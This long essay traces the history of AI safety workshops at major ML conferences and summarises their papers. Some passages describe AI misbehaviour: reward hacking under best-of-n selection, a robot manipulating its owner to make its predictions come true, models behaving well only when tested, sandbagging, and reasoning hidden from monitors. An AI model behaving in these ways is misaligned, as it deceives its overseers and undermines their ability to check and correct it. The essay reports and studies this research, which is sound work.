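The quantilizers beat the maximizer in all three games, but they clearly beat imitation only in Hopper, and only at the strictest setting. In Pinball, the one game where the theoretical guarantee applied, they did somewhat worse than the imitator. Carey nevertheless claims in the abstract that quantilization outperformed the baselines on these tasks, and Krakovna repeated the claim in the workshop report. Both summaries make the method look better than the results justify. Carey thanks the anonymous reviewers for suggesting improvements to the text, which is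 rare evidence of what workshop review contributed, but the reviewers evidently let the abstract stand.

Engineers now face the same trade-off with language models. In best-of-*n* sampling, a model writes *n* answers and a second model picks the one it scores highest. This can't make any answer more than *n* times as likely as before, so best-of-10 has the same bound as a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that with best-of-*n* and a broad class of similar methods, true quality rises and then falls as selection gets stricter. Relying less on the top score reduces the problem. *Best-of-$N$ Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests a similar remedy on models that control robots. With no selection, the model completed 43.8% of tasks safely. Choosing among several high-scoring actions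 out of 75 raised this by eight or nine percentage points at the better settings.

### Learning in a world with traps

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes an agent that asks a person to take over when it is unsure, whereas a quantilizer needs a person's behaviour to copy. Vanessa Kosoy, an independent researcher with a MIRI address, wanted a guarantee for agents that can make irreversible mistakes.

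Theorists usually judge a learning agent by its regret, the difference between its expected reward and the reward it would get from the best possible policy. If regret grows more slowly than time, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero, and the agent has in effect learned its environment. A trap makes this impossible. In Kosoy's example, an agent gets a reward of 1 per step as long as it takes action *a*, but if it ever takes action *b*, it moves to a state where it gets no reward for ever. In a second environment the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can't find out by experiment without risking all its future reward.

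Most earlier theory either assumed that there were no traps or divided time into episodes, so that a disaster in one episode didn't affect later ones. Algorithms whose guarantees rely on these assumptions typically explore at random and eventually fall into every trap they encounter. That is acceptable in a video game, but not in surgery or when flying an expensive spacecraft.

Kosoy's agent can let a human adviser choose the next action, then see what the adviser did and what happened. The adviser must be "sane", which means never entering a trap and having at least a small chance of taking the best long-term action. In the example, one request for help is enough, because if the adviser takes *a*, then *a* can't be the trap.

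The full algorithm has a finite list of hypotheses about how the environment works and how the adviser behaves. At regular intervals, the agent picks one at random, weighted by how likely it seems, and follows the best plan for it. Before each step, the agent delegates to the adviser if, under at least one remaining hypothesis, the adviser would never take the planned action. After each step, it updates its beliefs and drops hypotheses that have become very unlikely.

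Kosoy proves that regret then grows more slowly than the time horizon, which is roughly the number of steps over which reward counts. If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the limit on total regret grows only 1,000 times, so the limit on average regret per step falls to a tenth. The number of delegations grows about tenfold. An agent that always delegated would also avoid traps, but it might never do better than a mediocre adviser.

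The assumption about the adviser is the weakest part. Surgeons and pilots sometimes make fatal mistakes, and an agent may lead its adviser into situations no human has experienced. The proof also requires the true hypothesis to be among those the agent considers, and it covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions.

Kosoy had first described the method in a forum post, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, which relaxed an earlier, stronger assumption about the adviser. According to MIRI, Kosoy left one result from the forum work out of the paper for lack of space. That result was that, under certain assumptions, the agent will never let anything tamper with its reward or the advice it receives. Forum readers would probably have found it the most interesting result.

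Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, took up the same problem. They aim to maximize the chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round. An agent that is 99.9% safe in each of 1,000 rounds has only a 37% chance of surviving them all. They prove that in general an agent must either ask a mentor for help constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn by standard methods, the agent can come close to the mentor's safety while asking less and less often. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses this model as a step towards guarantees for agents whose actions have irreversible effects.

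### Coffee, lava and private regulators

In *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues studied systems that make their task easier by changing the world. Krakovna gives the example of a household robot that must predict whether its owner will want coffee, and wakes the owner early so that the answer is yes. An algorithm that optimizes only its present accuracy has no incentive to do this. The incentive can appear when a second algorithm repeatedly compares several learners and copies the most successful, because the second algorithm also selects for the delayed benefits of interfering. To remove this incentive, the group moved learners between copies of the environment so that none could benefit from its own interference.

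In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) trained agents on small grids with one goal square and one lava square. Even after 1,000 training grids, a standard agent still walked into the lava on some new ones. Averaging nine separately trained networks reduced these accidents, as did a classifier that blocked dangerous moves. In a harder game, where an agent commits to a jump several steps before it lands in the lava, averaging didn't help significantly. But disagreement between the networks helped predict an accident one step in advance, so an agent could use it to decide when to ask for human help.

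In the fifth paper, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, Clark and Hadfield (2020) propose that governments set the results they want and license private regulators to achieve them. The regulators would compete to find better methods, and AI companies would have to buy regulation from one of them. A company might prefer a lenient regulator, so governments would have to audit the regulators. Clark and Hadfield discuss the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis as a warning. The paper is long-term safety by Krakovna's count, but it is not a forum-style paper, because its idea builds on Hadfield's 2017 book about legal systems.

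### Where the five papers went

Only the regulatory paper seems to have been formally published later. Hadfield and Clark reworked its proposal in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which the law journal *Jurimetrics* published in 2026, seven years after SafeML. This counts as a conversion, although the paper was heavily rewritten. In the 2020 preprint, they thank participants at meetings in Chicago and at the National Bureau of Economic Research for comments, but don't mention SafeML.

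The other four have no known main-track or journal version. Every page of Carey's paper has the line "Published as a conference paper at ICLR 2019", which is wrong and comes from ICLR's document template. Kosoy's paper remained a preprint. Discussion of it continued on the forums, where *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety* explains how it fits into a larger research programme. Kenton and colleagues added the harder game in a longer preprint that July, but their research group lists only the workshop as its venue.

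*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) is a retitled version of the paper SafeML accepted, with a simulated news recommender added. The proposed remedy had worked in the simple tests but was ineffective in the recommender, so the later version is more cautious.

Institutional support can't explain these results as easily as it could explain those at AISafety. Krueger's co-authors at the workshop included Leike and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Kenton's group was at Oxford. Some of the near-term papers listed in *Accepted papers* did reach main tracks that year. One by Hadi Salman and colleagues, on verifying neural networks, appeared at NeurIPS. Another, by Dan Hendrycks, Kimin Lee and Mantas Mazeika, appeared at ICML, but they had to submit it in January, more than a month before SafeML's deadline.

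## The ML Safety workshop at NeurIPS 2022

Krakovna, one of SafeML's organizers, also helped organize the Workshop on Machine Learning Safety, which met at NeurIPS on December 9, 2022. On LessWrong, the organizers announced it as, to their knowledge, the first workshop at a top machine learning conference to emphasize and explicitly discuss existential risk. An existential risk is one that could permanently cut short humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or otherwise. The claim is true if read narrowly, because SafeML had accepted five papers on long-term safety but hadn't, like the NeurIPS workshop, offered $50,000 to authors who could explain how their work related to existential risk.

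The workshop took place online. NeurIPS held most of that year's workshops in New Orleans on December 2 and 3, and about a quarter of them online a week later. Forum writers could therefore take part without a travel budget. But a vision researcher in New Orleans for something else couldn't wander in and read posters, which is one way workshops reach people who aren't already interested. NeurIPS (2022) also advertised a separate social for anyone curious about AI safety, which may have been the better place to meet strangers.

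### The organizers

NeurIPS's *Workshops* lists Dan Hendrycks, Krakovna, Dawn Song, Jacob Steinhardt and Nicholas Carlini as the organizers. In *ML Safety*, Hendrycks mentions recently completing a doctorate at Berkeley, advised by Song and Steinhardt, and becoming director of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit. Song was a Berkeley professor known for work on computer security and had co-organized ICLR's *Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems* in 2021. Steinhardt had organized the 2016 workshops as a student and was now an assistant professor. Carlini was a research scientist at Google, and Krakovna was one at DeepMind.

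The organizers were more senior than those of the 2017 NIPS workshop, though the person listed first, whose centre paid for the prizes, had only just finished a doctorate. The speakers were established too. NeurIPS's *Panel Discussion* (2022) included at least three academics who had not become known through the forums: Sharon Li, who works on detecting unfamiliar inputs, Bo Li, who works on robustness, and Dorsa Sadigh, who studies how robots learn from people.

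### Four kinds of safety

The organizers divided safety into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 research agenda by Hendrycks, Carlini, Steinhardt and John Schulman of OpenAI, had set out the same four areas. In a comment for the Alignment Newsletter, Hendrycks explained that they had written it for machine learning researchers. Hendrycks thought solving the problems would take thousands of people, so the discussion could not stay inside the small effective altruism community, which overlapped heavily with the forums. The goal was for more than a third of machine learning researchers to work on safety.

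Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, connect the four areas to an equation from safety engineering:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The multiplication signs only mean that the three factors interact. A chemical company can reduce the risk of a leak by using less dangerous chemicals (hazard), building the plant far from towns (exposure) or giving its workers protective clothing (vulnerability). The table shows how the same scheme applies to AI and which forum concerns could fit under each heading.

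| Area | Aim | Related forum concern | Factor it reduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Withstand adversaries and unusual situations | A powerful AI as the adversary | Vulnerability |
| Monitoring | Detect misuse and hidden behaviour | Reading a model's goals; catching deception | Exposure |
| Alignment | Represent human values and pursue them safely | Corrigibility; power-seeking | Hazard |
| Systemic safety | Use machine learning to reduce wider risks from how people handle AI | Cooperation; better decisions by institutions | All three |

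The scheme gave forum writers a vocabulary that NeurIPS reviewers already used. On the forums, a "treacherous turn" is when a system that behaved well only because it was too weak to do otherwise turns against its makers. Though a reviewer might have dismissed that as science fiction, many reviewers knew about trojans, which are also hidden behaviours that appear only under certain conditions. Trojans are also called backdoors, and IBM's team had won a prize at SafeAI for work on them. Hendrycks and Mazeika make the comparison between trojans and treacherous turns, but acknowledge that hidden behaviour in advanced systems may be very different from today's trojans.

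The organizers also adjusted their wording for each audience. On LessWrong they wrote about existential risk. In the ML Safety Newsletter, which had more machine learning readers, they described the prizes as being for work on "catastrophic or existential risks". The official NeurIPS abstract mentions only "long-term and long-tail safety risks", much as the abstract for the 2016 workshop had left out value learning.

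### What an analysis had to contain

Authors could submit a paper without mentioning existential risk. Half of the $100,000 in prize money was for the best papers, and the other half was for authors who added an appendix analyzing how their work related to existential risk from AI. The analysis had to engage with existing arguments for such risks or with strategies for reducing them.

Earlier that year, Hendrycks and Mazeika had published a guide to writing an x-risk analysis. It includes a 15-question form called an X-Risk Sheet, which they filled in for several existing papers. Seven questions need written answers and eight are boxes to tick.

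The first half is about long-term effects. Authors explain how the work is supposed to reduce existential risk, which dangers it affects directly, and which contributing factors, such as an organization's safety culture, it affects indirectly. They also describe a future situation in which the research could prevent a sudden, large loss of life. Then they tick a box for each weakness that applies:

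- The results are fragile.
- It is implausible that any system could do much better than people at the task.
- The method relies on human reliability or expert supervision.
- The method costs a lot in performance or economic value, so competitors would be tempted to drop it.

In the second half, authors consider whether their work also makes AI more capable. They argue that it improves safety more than capabilities, and then have to describe a way it could bring danger sooner. The other four boxes cover signs that the work is really capabilities research, and authors can note any doubts under the last question.

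The indirect effects matter because most safety research doesn't prevent any particular disaster. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that accidents in complex systems rarely have a single root cause, and that a researcher who had to show how a paper would directly avert a catastrophe would overlook much of what keeps a chemical plant safe. A cheaper monitoring tool can reduce risk because more companies will install it.

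They also give robustness researchers a reason to care about small gains. If a system succeeds with probability p, its "nines of reliability" are

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. For most products there is a point at which the remaining failures are tolerable. An existential catastrophe can happen only once, and Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that each further nine therefore stays valuable. If the chance of such a catastrophe were a constant 1% a year, civilization would last 100 years on average. At 0.1% it would last 1,000.

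### Safety and capabilities

The most contentious part of the guide is the comparison with capabilities. A more intelligent model may avoid some accidents, but it can also do more damage if it has bad aims or someone misuses it. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore don't count a better score on a safety measure as clear progress if the model has simply become better at everything. They ask researchers to report a measure of general ability alongside the safety measure. Suppose two methods raise a model's score for detecting unfamiliar images from 80 to 85. If one leaves the model's accuracy on ordinary images unchanged and the other raises it by ten points, only the first has clearly improved safety relative to general ability.

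By this standard, some popular alignment research looks doubtful. Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that training language models on human preferences, as developers were already doing, can amount to making them smarter, because users prefer smarter models. They would prefer that researchers teach models about lasting human values, or work on honesty separately from accuracy.

They consider the objection that some safety problems appear only in more capable systems, so safety researchers have to help build them. They answer that other people will build those systems anyway, and that there are enough neglected problems to work on in the meantime. This is persuasive for an academic group choosing its next project, but less so for someone at a leading laboratory who wants to test whether oversight works on the newest model, because they may be studying the same method that makes the model follow instructions.

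### Paying for the analyses

Machine learning researchers had little professional reason to think about existential risk in 2022. A paragraph on the subject would not get a paper into a main track and might have put off a reviewer. Prize money gave them a reason to discuss it, at least in an appendix, and an author who wanted to win had to read some of the arguments first. The sum was not unusually large for the time. The same issue of the ML Safety Newsletter advertised five other competitions, whose prize funds included $250,000 for finding tasks on which larger language models do worse and $625,000 for forecasting.

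Authors might write the paper they had already planned and add an appendix for the money, since a clever author can connect almost anything to human extinction. The worked examples in the guide show how easy it is to judge a paper favourably. Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in a sheet for their own earlier paper on detecting anomalies. They conceded that the technology could help totalitarian governments, but concluded that the benefits outweighed this and that the paper improved the balance between safety and capabilities. In the sheet for *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, a theoretical paper by Turner and others, they answered "N/A" to the question about how the work might bring danger closer.

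CAIS's own later estimates partly support the worry. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) describes a model of the workshop's effects, built for CAIS, which assumes that people submitting papers did not work on significantly more relevant topics while preparing them. In the model, the benefit comes afterwards, from a small shift in what authors and attendees study over the rest of their careers.

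The model measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is roughly a year of work by an average research scientist on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness.

| Option | Cost | Research years gained | Gain per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| The workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| The same workshop with $75,000 less in prizes | $35,000 | 250 | 7,000 |
| The ML Safety social at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
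| A year's funding for one talented scientist | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |

By these figures, the first $35,000 bought 250 research years and the next $75,000 bought only 110, about a fifth as much per dollar. The prizes look like the least efficient part of the workshop, although the model doesn't separate money for risk analyses from money for best papers.

None of these numbers deserves much trust. The model's builders call its assumptions "first-pass guesses" and say they gave most of them only brief thought. The result depends almost entirely on how much a day online changes someone's career, which nobody measured. A better test would compare what the entrants published over the next few years with what similar researchers who hadn't entered published, and the model's builders recommend something like this for future assessments.

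### The programme

The numbers of submissions, acceptances and reviewers do not seem to be public, so the acceptance rate can't be calculated. Authors submitted through CMT, a Microsoft system that keeps submissions and reviews private. The deadline was September 30, and NeurIPS required all workshops to announce their decisions by October 20, which left reviewers less than three weeks. Attendance is also uncertain, but the CAIS model's estimated cost of about $200 per participant implies roughly 550 people, counting authors and anyone who watched at least one complete presentation.

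Safety researchers highlighted 15 of the accepted papers that week. Four (27%) were clearly forum-style, and a looser definition would add two more, bringing the share to 40%. The rest were mostly about unfamiliar inputs and attacks on models. Safety researchers were more likely to notice papers close to their own interests, so the forum-style share of the whole programme was probably lower, perhaps nearer the 14% at SafeML than the 30% at AISafety in 2019.

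Safety engineers also took part, with a paper that would have suited SafeAI. *System Safety Engineering for Social and Ethical ML Risks* (Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues, 2022) applied an established hazard analysis method to the databases that many American states use to monitor drug prescriptions. Some of these databases rely on a machine-learning risk score.

### Side effects again

*All's Well That Ends Well: Avoiding Side Effects with Distance-Impact Penalties*, by Charlie Griffin, Joar Skalse, Lewis Hammond and Alessandro Abate, won one of the best-paper prizes, according to *Best Paper Award at recent NeurIPS Workshop* from Oxford's Department of Computer Science. The winners of the risk analysis prizes are harder to trace.

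Griffin and coauthors studied the problem of the robot and the vase. They penalized an agent's impact using bespoke measures of the distance between states, rather than a general-purpose penalty such as relative reachability or attainable utility. They found that these bespoke penalties could prevent side effects while still letting the agent finish its task. A tailored measure lets designers specify which changes matter, so the tenth broken vase can count as much as the first. But somebody has to choose the measure, and leaving something out of it could be as harmful as leaving something out of the reward. The paper has no known main-track version.

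### Goals that no reward expresses

Skalse and Abate had a second paper at the workshop, *The Reward Hypothesis is False*. The reward hypothesis, an assumption behind most reinforcement learning, is that every goal amounts to maximizing the expected total of a single numerical signal.

One class of counterexamples involves several objectives. Suppose an agent serves two people and should do as well as it can for whichever is worse off. Plan A gives them 10 and 0, and plan B gives them 0 and 10. Tossing a coin between the plans gives each person 5 on average, which is better than either plan by this standard. But under any reward function, the expected reward of the coin toss is the average of the rewards for A and B. An average can't be higher than both, so no reward function can rank the coin toss above both plans.

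Another class, which Skalse and Abate call modal tasks, depends on what an agent could do as well as what it does, such as an instruction to always remain able to return to the starting state. An ordinary reward depends on the states an agent visits and the actions it takes. If a robot walks the same route into the same room in two buildings, but the door locks behind it in one of them, it receives the same reward in both even though it has broken the instruction in only one. Designers who already know which doors lock can write a suitable reward for that building, but they will need a different one for the next building.

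This bears directly on side effects, because relative reachability also measures what an agent could still do. Rewards could still be useful for safety, since an approximation may be good enough in practice. A revised version, *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, appeared at the conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in the summer of 2023. It counts as a conversion, and comments from the workshop came early enough that they could have helped.

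### A circuit in a language model

*Interpretability in the Wild*, by Kevin Wang, Alexandre Variengien, Arthur Conmy, Buck Shlegeris and Steinhardt, came from Redwood Research, a nonprofit whose staff often posted on the Alignment Forum. They studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object.

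The model has 144 attention heads, components that move information from one word to another. Wang and the others traced the behaviour to 26 of them. Some detect that John appears twice, others use this to direct attention away from John, and a last group, the "name movers", copies the remaining name to the output. To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the activity of everything outside these 26 heads with average values. The 26 heads preserved 87% of the difference between the model's scores for Mary and John.

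"Interpretability in the Wild" also reports backup heads that take over when the name mover heads are switched off. An engineer who disabled one component and saw no change might wrongly conclude that the model hadn't been using it, which would be a serious mistake when checking a model for dangerous behaviour. The result covers one narrow task in a small model and took a lot of manual work.

The paper later appeared at the main ICLR 2023 conference, though the deadline for that conference had passed before the workshop reviewed any submissions. Steinhardt was both an author of the paper and an organizer of the workshop, a combination NeurIPS has since banned.

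### Debate without a benefit

Researchers at OpenAI had proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that have more knowledge than their supervisors. Two systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right, in the hope that a lie is easier to expose than to defend.

Alicia Parrish, Samuel Bowman and others, mostly at New York University, tested the idea with people in place of the AI systems. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, judges had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage that they had too little time to read properly. Some also saw an argument for each answer, followed by a round of counter-arguments. The group had already found that a single round of arguments didn't help. With two rounds, judges were still about as accurate as they were without any arguments.

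The experiment was a fair test of a short written exchange, but not of debate in general. The workshop paper has no known main-track version, though Bowman later co-authored *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, which appeared at ICML in 2024. In that study, language models argued and the judges could see the passage only through quotations. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 60% without it. The 2024 paper is at most a distant successor, but it addresses the same question on which the workshop paper had reported a negative result.

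### Why there was no second edition

The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Field Building* lists the 2022 workshop among its past projects and mentions no later one. NeurIPS does not name rejected proposals, so it is unclear whether the organizers applied again in 2023, when the acceptance rate for proposals fell sharply.

The organizers had some reasons not to hold another workshop in 2023. Funding for AI safety had become tighter after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose charitable fund had been one of the field's large donors, collapsed in November 2022. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) also had other ways to reach researchers. In 2023 it offered them free computing power and helped run a NeurIPS competition on detecting trojans and provoking harmful output from language models, which drew more than 125 teams. The cost estimates came out in July 2023, after workshop proposals were due, so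 they can't have influenced a decision about that year's conference. Anyone at CAIS who believed them would have had a reason to hold more socials and offer smaller prizes.

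## The language model workshop SoLaR, 2023 to 2025

A year after the ML Safety workshop, NeurIPS hosted Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR) in New Orleans on December 16, 2023. The organizers wanted work on language models that addressed fairness, privacy, law or safety. SoLaR returned to NeurIPS in December 2024 and moved to the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM) in October 2025. The organizers of the 2022 ML Safety workshop had offered prizes for writing about existential risk. SoLaR's organizers used the vocabulary of responsible AI instead, but alignment researchers still submitted papers.

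### The twelve organizers

NeurIPS's *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)* (2023) lists twelve organizers. Three held faculty posts: David Krueger at Cambridge, Samuel Bowman at New York University and Jakob Foerster at Oxford. Krueger had been a student when he helped organize the 2017 NIPS workshop. Su Lin Blodgett was a researcher at Microsoft and Roberta Raileanu at Meta.

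Most of the other seven were doctoral students. Usman Anwar, first on the list, was Krueger's student, and the Future of Life Institute's *Usman Anwar* includes impact regularizers among his research topics. On GitHub, Robert Kirk of University College London listed AI safety and alignment among his interests. Yawen Duan's position in 2023 is unclear, but Duan later worked on AI governance at Concordia AI and the Safe AI Forum, according to MATS's *Yawen Duan*. Xin Chen is apparently the Xin Cynthia Chen who helped organize SafeAI in 2020.

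A quarter of the team were faculty, so "senior-organized" is fair if it means that professors took part, but not if it means that they made up most of the team or did most of the work. No public record shows who recruited the reviewers, invited the speakers or wrote the proposal. NeurIPS lists Anwar first and Krueger second in both years, which weakly suggests that a student led the project with an adviser's support.

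Half the team changed in 2024, while Anwar, Krueger, Kirk, Duan, Chen and Alan Chan stayed. The newcomers included Yejin Choi, who had been an invited speaker the year before, and Maarten Sap, both professors known for research on language and social norms. The 2023 and 2024 teams each had twelve members, more than the limit of eight that NeurIPS introduced in 2026.

### Ethics and alignment under one title

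AI ethics researchers and alignment researchers often disagreed about priorities. Many in the first group thought that talk of future superintelligence drew attention away from people whom existing systems already harmed, as Virginia Dignum later argued at AAAI. SoLaR's organizers wanted the two groups at the same workshop. NeurIPS's *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)* (2024) states this goal explicitly, with the example of collaboration between the AI safety and FATE (fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics) communities. The organizers also wanted technical researchers to talk to people in policy.

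The 2024 call for papers lists nine technical topics. One covers alignment, safety and robustness, and the others include privacy, bias, interpretability and uses of language models for social good. The organizers' suggested reading is just as mixed, and includes *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 critique of large language models that ethics researchers often cite, and *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, which Krueger co-wrote. A separate track took papers from philosophy, law and policy, including philosophical work on what alignment means.

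The 2023 speakers came from both groups. Deborah Raji, known for exposing bias in commercial face recognition, spoke on evaluating real-world harms. Owain Evans, who had also spoken at the 2017 NIPS workshop, gave the last talk of the day, on whether language models can reason without writing out their steps. If they can, someone checking the written steps for bad intentions could miss part of a model's reasoning. The economist Anton Korinek covered economic disruption and alignment in a single talk.

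In 2024 the organizers held a panel on whether it is socially responsible to keep pursuing more general and capable models. SoLaR lists the panellists as Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who had warned of catastrophic risks; Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of *Stochastic Parrots*; and Jeff Clune. An alignment researcher and an ethicist could both have strong views on that question without accepting each other's reasons.

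The accepted papers were similarly varied. Of the 60 in 2023, ten (17%) were about bias, stereotypes or hateful language, four were about privacy, and four proposed or discussed regulation. Several showed that people could get around chatbots' safety training, and one of those won the best-paper award.

### A problem that belonged to both groups

*Understanding Hidden Context in Preference Learning*, by Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, is the best argument for combining the subjects. Developers commonly ask people which of two chatbot answers they prefer, fit a scoring function to their choices, and train the chatbot to score highly. But people's preferences differ, and the scoring function usually ignores who made each choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this procedure in effect ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option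 by how often voters prefer it to the others.

Suppose 60 people would each benefit by 1 more from answer A than from answer B, and another 40 would each benefit by 10 more from B than from A. If everyone always picks the answer they prefer, A wins 60% of the comparisons and gets the higher score, even though B would produce a total gain of 400 and A only 60. With two options, a Borda count is a majority vote, so the strength of the minority's preference doesn't affect the result.

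A fairness researcher would notice the 40 people who lose, and an alignment researcher would notice that the system maximizes something its designers never chose. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that annotators have an incentive to misreport their preferences, because doing so can shift the result. They propose estimating a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number, so developers can see where people disagree.

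### Did the title widen the audience or hide the motive?

The programme supports the view that SoLaR widened the audience. A researcher who came for Raji's talk could meet people working on deception in language models at the same poster session. Choi evidently liked the workshop enough to help run it the next year. Nobody seems to have measured whether attending changed people's research. The review process also did less to mix the groups than the workshop's title suggests. In 2024 the technical and sociotechnical tracks had separate pools of reviewers, so a philosopher's paper on alignment probably went to people from the humanities or policy. This gave authors reviewers who understood their methods, but it meant that most contact between fields had to happen at the workshop itself.

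The suspicion that the title hid the alignment motive rests mainly on the 2023 description, in which the organizers promised to promote "fairness, equity, accountability, transparency, and safety" and did not use the word "alignment". Yet the first organizer listed stated in his Future of Life Institute profile that he aimed to develop "human-aligned AI systems". A fairness researcher who thought alignment research misguided could have submitted a paper without realizing how many of the organizers cared about alignment, and so have lent that research credibility.

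I don't find this very convincing. The organizers' interests were public, Korinek's talk had alignment in its title, and by 2024 the description mentioned both AI safety and the pursuit of artificial general intelligence. The organizers chose a title that more people could accept, much as Steinhardt had done with "reliable machine learning" in 2016. But they didn't mention existential risk, so a newcomer would have learned less than at the 2022 workshop about why some of the authors had chosen their problems.

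In *The Empty Signifier Problem*, a paper at the first SoLaR, Hannah Rose Kirk, Bertie Vidgen and others compared "alignment" to terms that political movements rally around because each supporter can interpret them differently. They asked researchers to specify which aspects of a model's behaviour they care about, how they define those aspects, and who decided. Kirk returned in 2024 as an invited speaker.

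### Review without published acceptance rates

SoLaR accepted 60 papers in 2023, including 16 spotlights, and 71 in 2024, including six spotlights. The organizers do not seem to have published submission numbers for any year, so outsiders cannot calculate an acceptance rate. It is also unclear how the organizers recruited reviewers.

The 2024 rules are better documented. Papers could be up to five pages long, excluding references and appendices, and review was double-blind, with at least two reviewers per paper. The 71 accepted papers alone would have needed at least 142 reviews in the 25 days between the deadline and the decisions. Authors could see their reviews, which is what a forum writer with no academic contacts would most want from the process. The organizers encouraged a statement about each paper's social impact but didn't require one.

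SoLaR had no formal proceedings in 2024, and authors could submit a paper there and to NeurIPS or ICLR at the same time. The organizers also accepted legal and policy papers already published in archival venues outside machine learning. They kept nearly all these rules in 2025, and SoLaR's *Submission Guide* (2025) states that all papers are non-archival.

Some organizers submitted work to their own workshop. Chan co-wrote three of the 2023 papers, including one with Krueger and Ben Bucknall, who had presented a poster at SafeAI. That paper argues that cheaper ways of adapting downloadable models increase hazard, and it uses the same division into hazard, exposure and vulnerability as Hendrycks and Mazeika's guide. Choi, Sap and two other organizers co-wrote a 2024 paper. These were four of 131 papers, so they can't have distorted the programme much.

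### Forum research in the programme

About eight of the 60 papers in 2023 (13%) were clearly forum-style. A looser definition that included more work on interpretability, cooperation between AI systems and learning from human preferences would raise the number to about 16 (27%). The 13% figure is close to SafeML's 14%, though SafeML's organizers counted long-term safety papers, a slightly different category.

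*Towards a Situational Awareness Benchmark for LLMs*, by Rudolf Laine, Alexander Meinke and Evans, is the clearest example. It relates to the old forum worry that a model might behave well only during tests. The first part of the benchmark tests whether a model can identify what it can and can't influence in the world. The second tests whether it can tell which stage of its development a text comes from, such as training or actual use. Only the most capable models did better than chance. Telling a model that it was a language model raised its score on the first part by 9 to 21 percentage points but had mixed effects on the second.

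Jan Kulveit compared language models to agents in a theory from neuroscience, and concluded that the main thing the models lacked was a tight loop between acting and seeing the results. Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr asked how people could evaluate a system that outperforms them. They looked for contradictions, such as a chess engine giving opposite verdicts on equivalent positions. Three more of the eight papers examined the inner workings of language models, and one of these traced lying to a small set of attention heads. Nandi Schoots co-wrote the remaining two, on contrast-consistent search and selective pruning, and had also co-written a paper for SafeAI in 2021.

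Judging by their titles, about ten of the 71 papers in 2024 (14%) were forum-style. Three of these were about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, or about how to bring out abilities that a model conceals. Teun van der Weij and Felix Hofstätter co-wrote all three, so the count partly reflects one productive group.

### Looking for truth without labels

Contrast-consistent search is a way to find out whether a model internally represents a statement as true, which may differ from what it writes. Collin Burns, Steinhardt and two others introduced it in December 2022. A year earlier, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded, had described a closely related problem on the Alignment Forum. People might need to know which answers a powerful system represents as true on questions they can't answer themselves. They would then have no correct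 answers to train a detector on.

The method relies on a logical fact, that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It works in four steps:

1. Take a set of yes-or-no questions and write each one twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no".
2. Run the model on both versions and record its activations, the numbers it computes internally. Subtract the average for each version, so that the words "yes" and "no" don't give the answer away.
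3. Train a probe, a very simple classifier, that turns each set of activations into a probability of being true.
4. Choose the probe that minimizes a loss, a measure of error, that doesn't depend on the right answers.

If p is the probe's output for the "yes" version and q its output for the "no" version, the loss for one question is

(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)²

The first term penalizes inconsistency, because the two probabilities should add up to 1. The second penalizes indecision, because a probe that always output 0.5 would be consistent but useless.

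| p | q | Inconsistency | Indecision | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

Swapping p and q doesn't change the loss, so the method can sort statements into two groups without showing which group is true. Someone still has to determine that, for example by using a few questions whose answers they know.

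Hugo Fry, Schoots and three others looked at the choice of loss in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*. They proposed a new one, the midpoint-displacement loss. A little algebra shows why these two quantities are natural. Let m be the midpoint of p and q, and d the distance between them. The original loss is then

4(m − ½)² + (m − d/2)²

so it already rewards a midpoint near one half and a large distance. The new loss has an adjustable setting, which presumably controls the balance between the two. At one value, Fry and colleagues got a probe almost identical to the original. At a better value they got a higher accuracy on test questions, though they call this result tentative.

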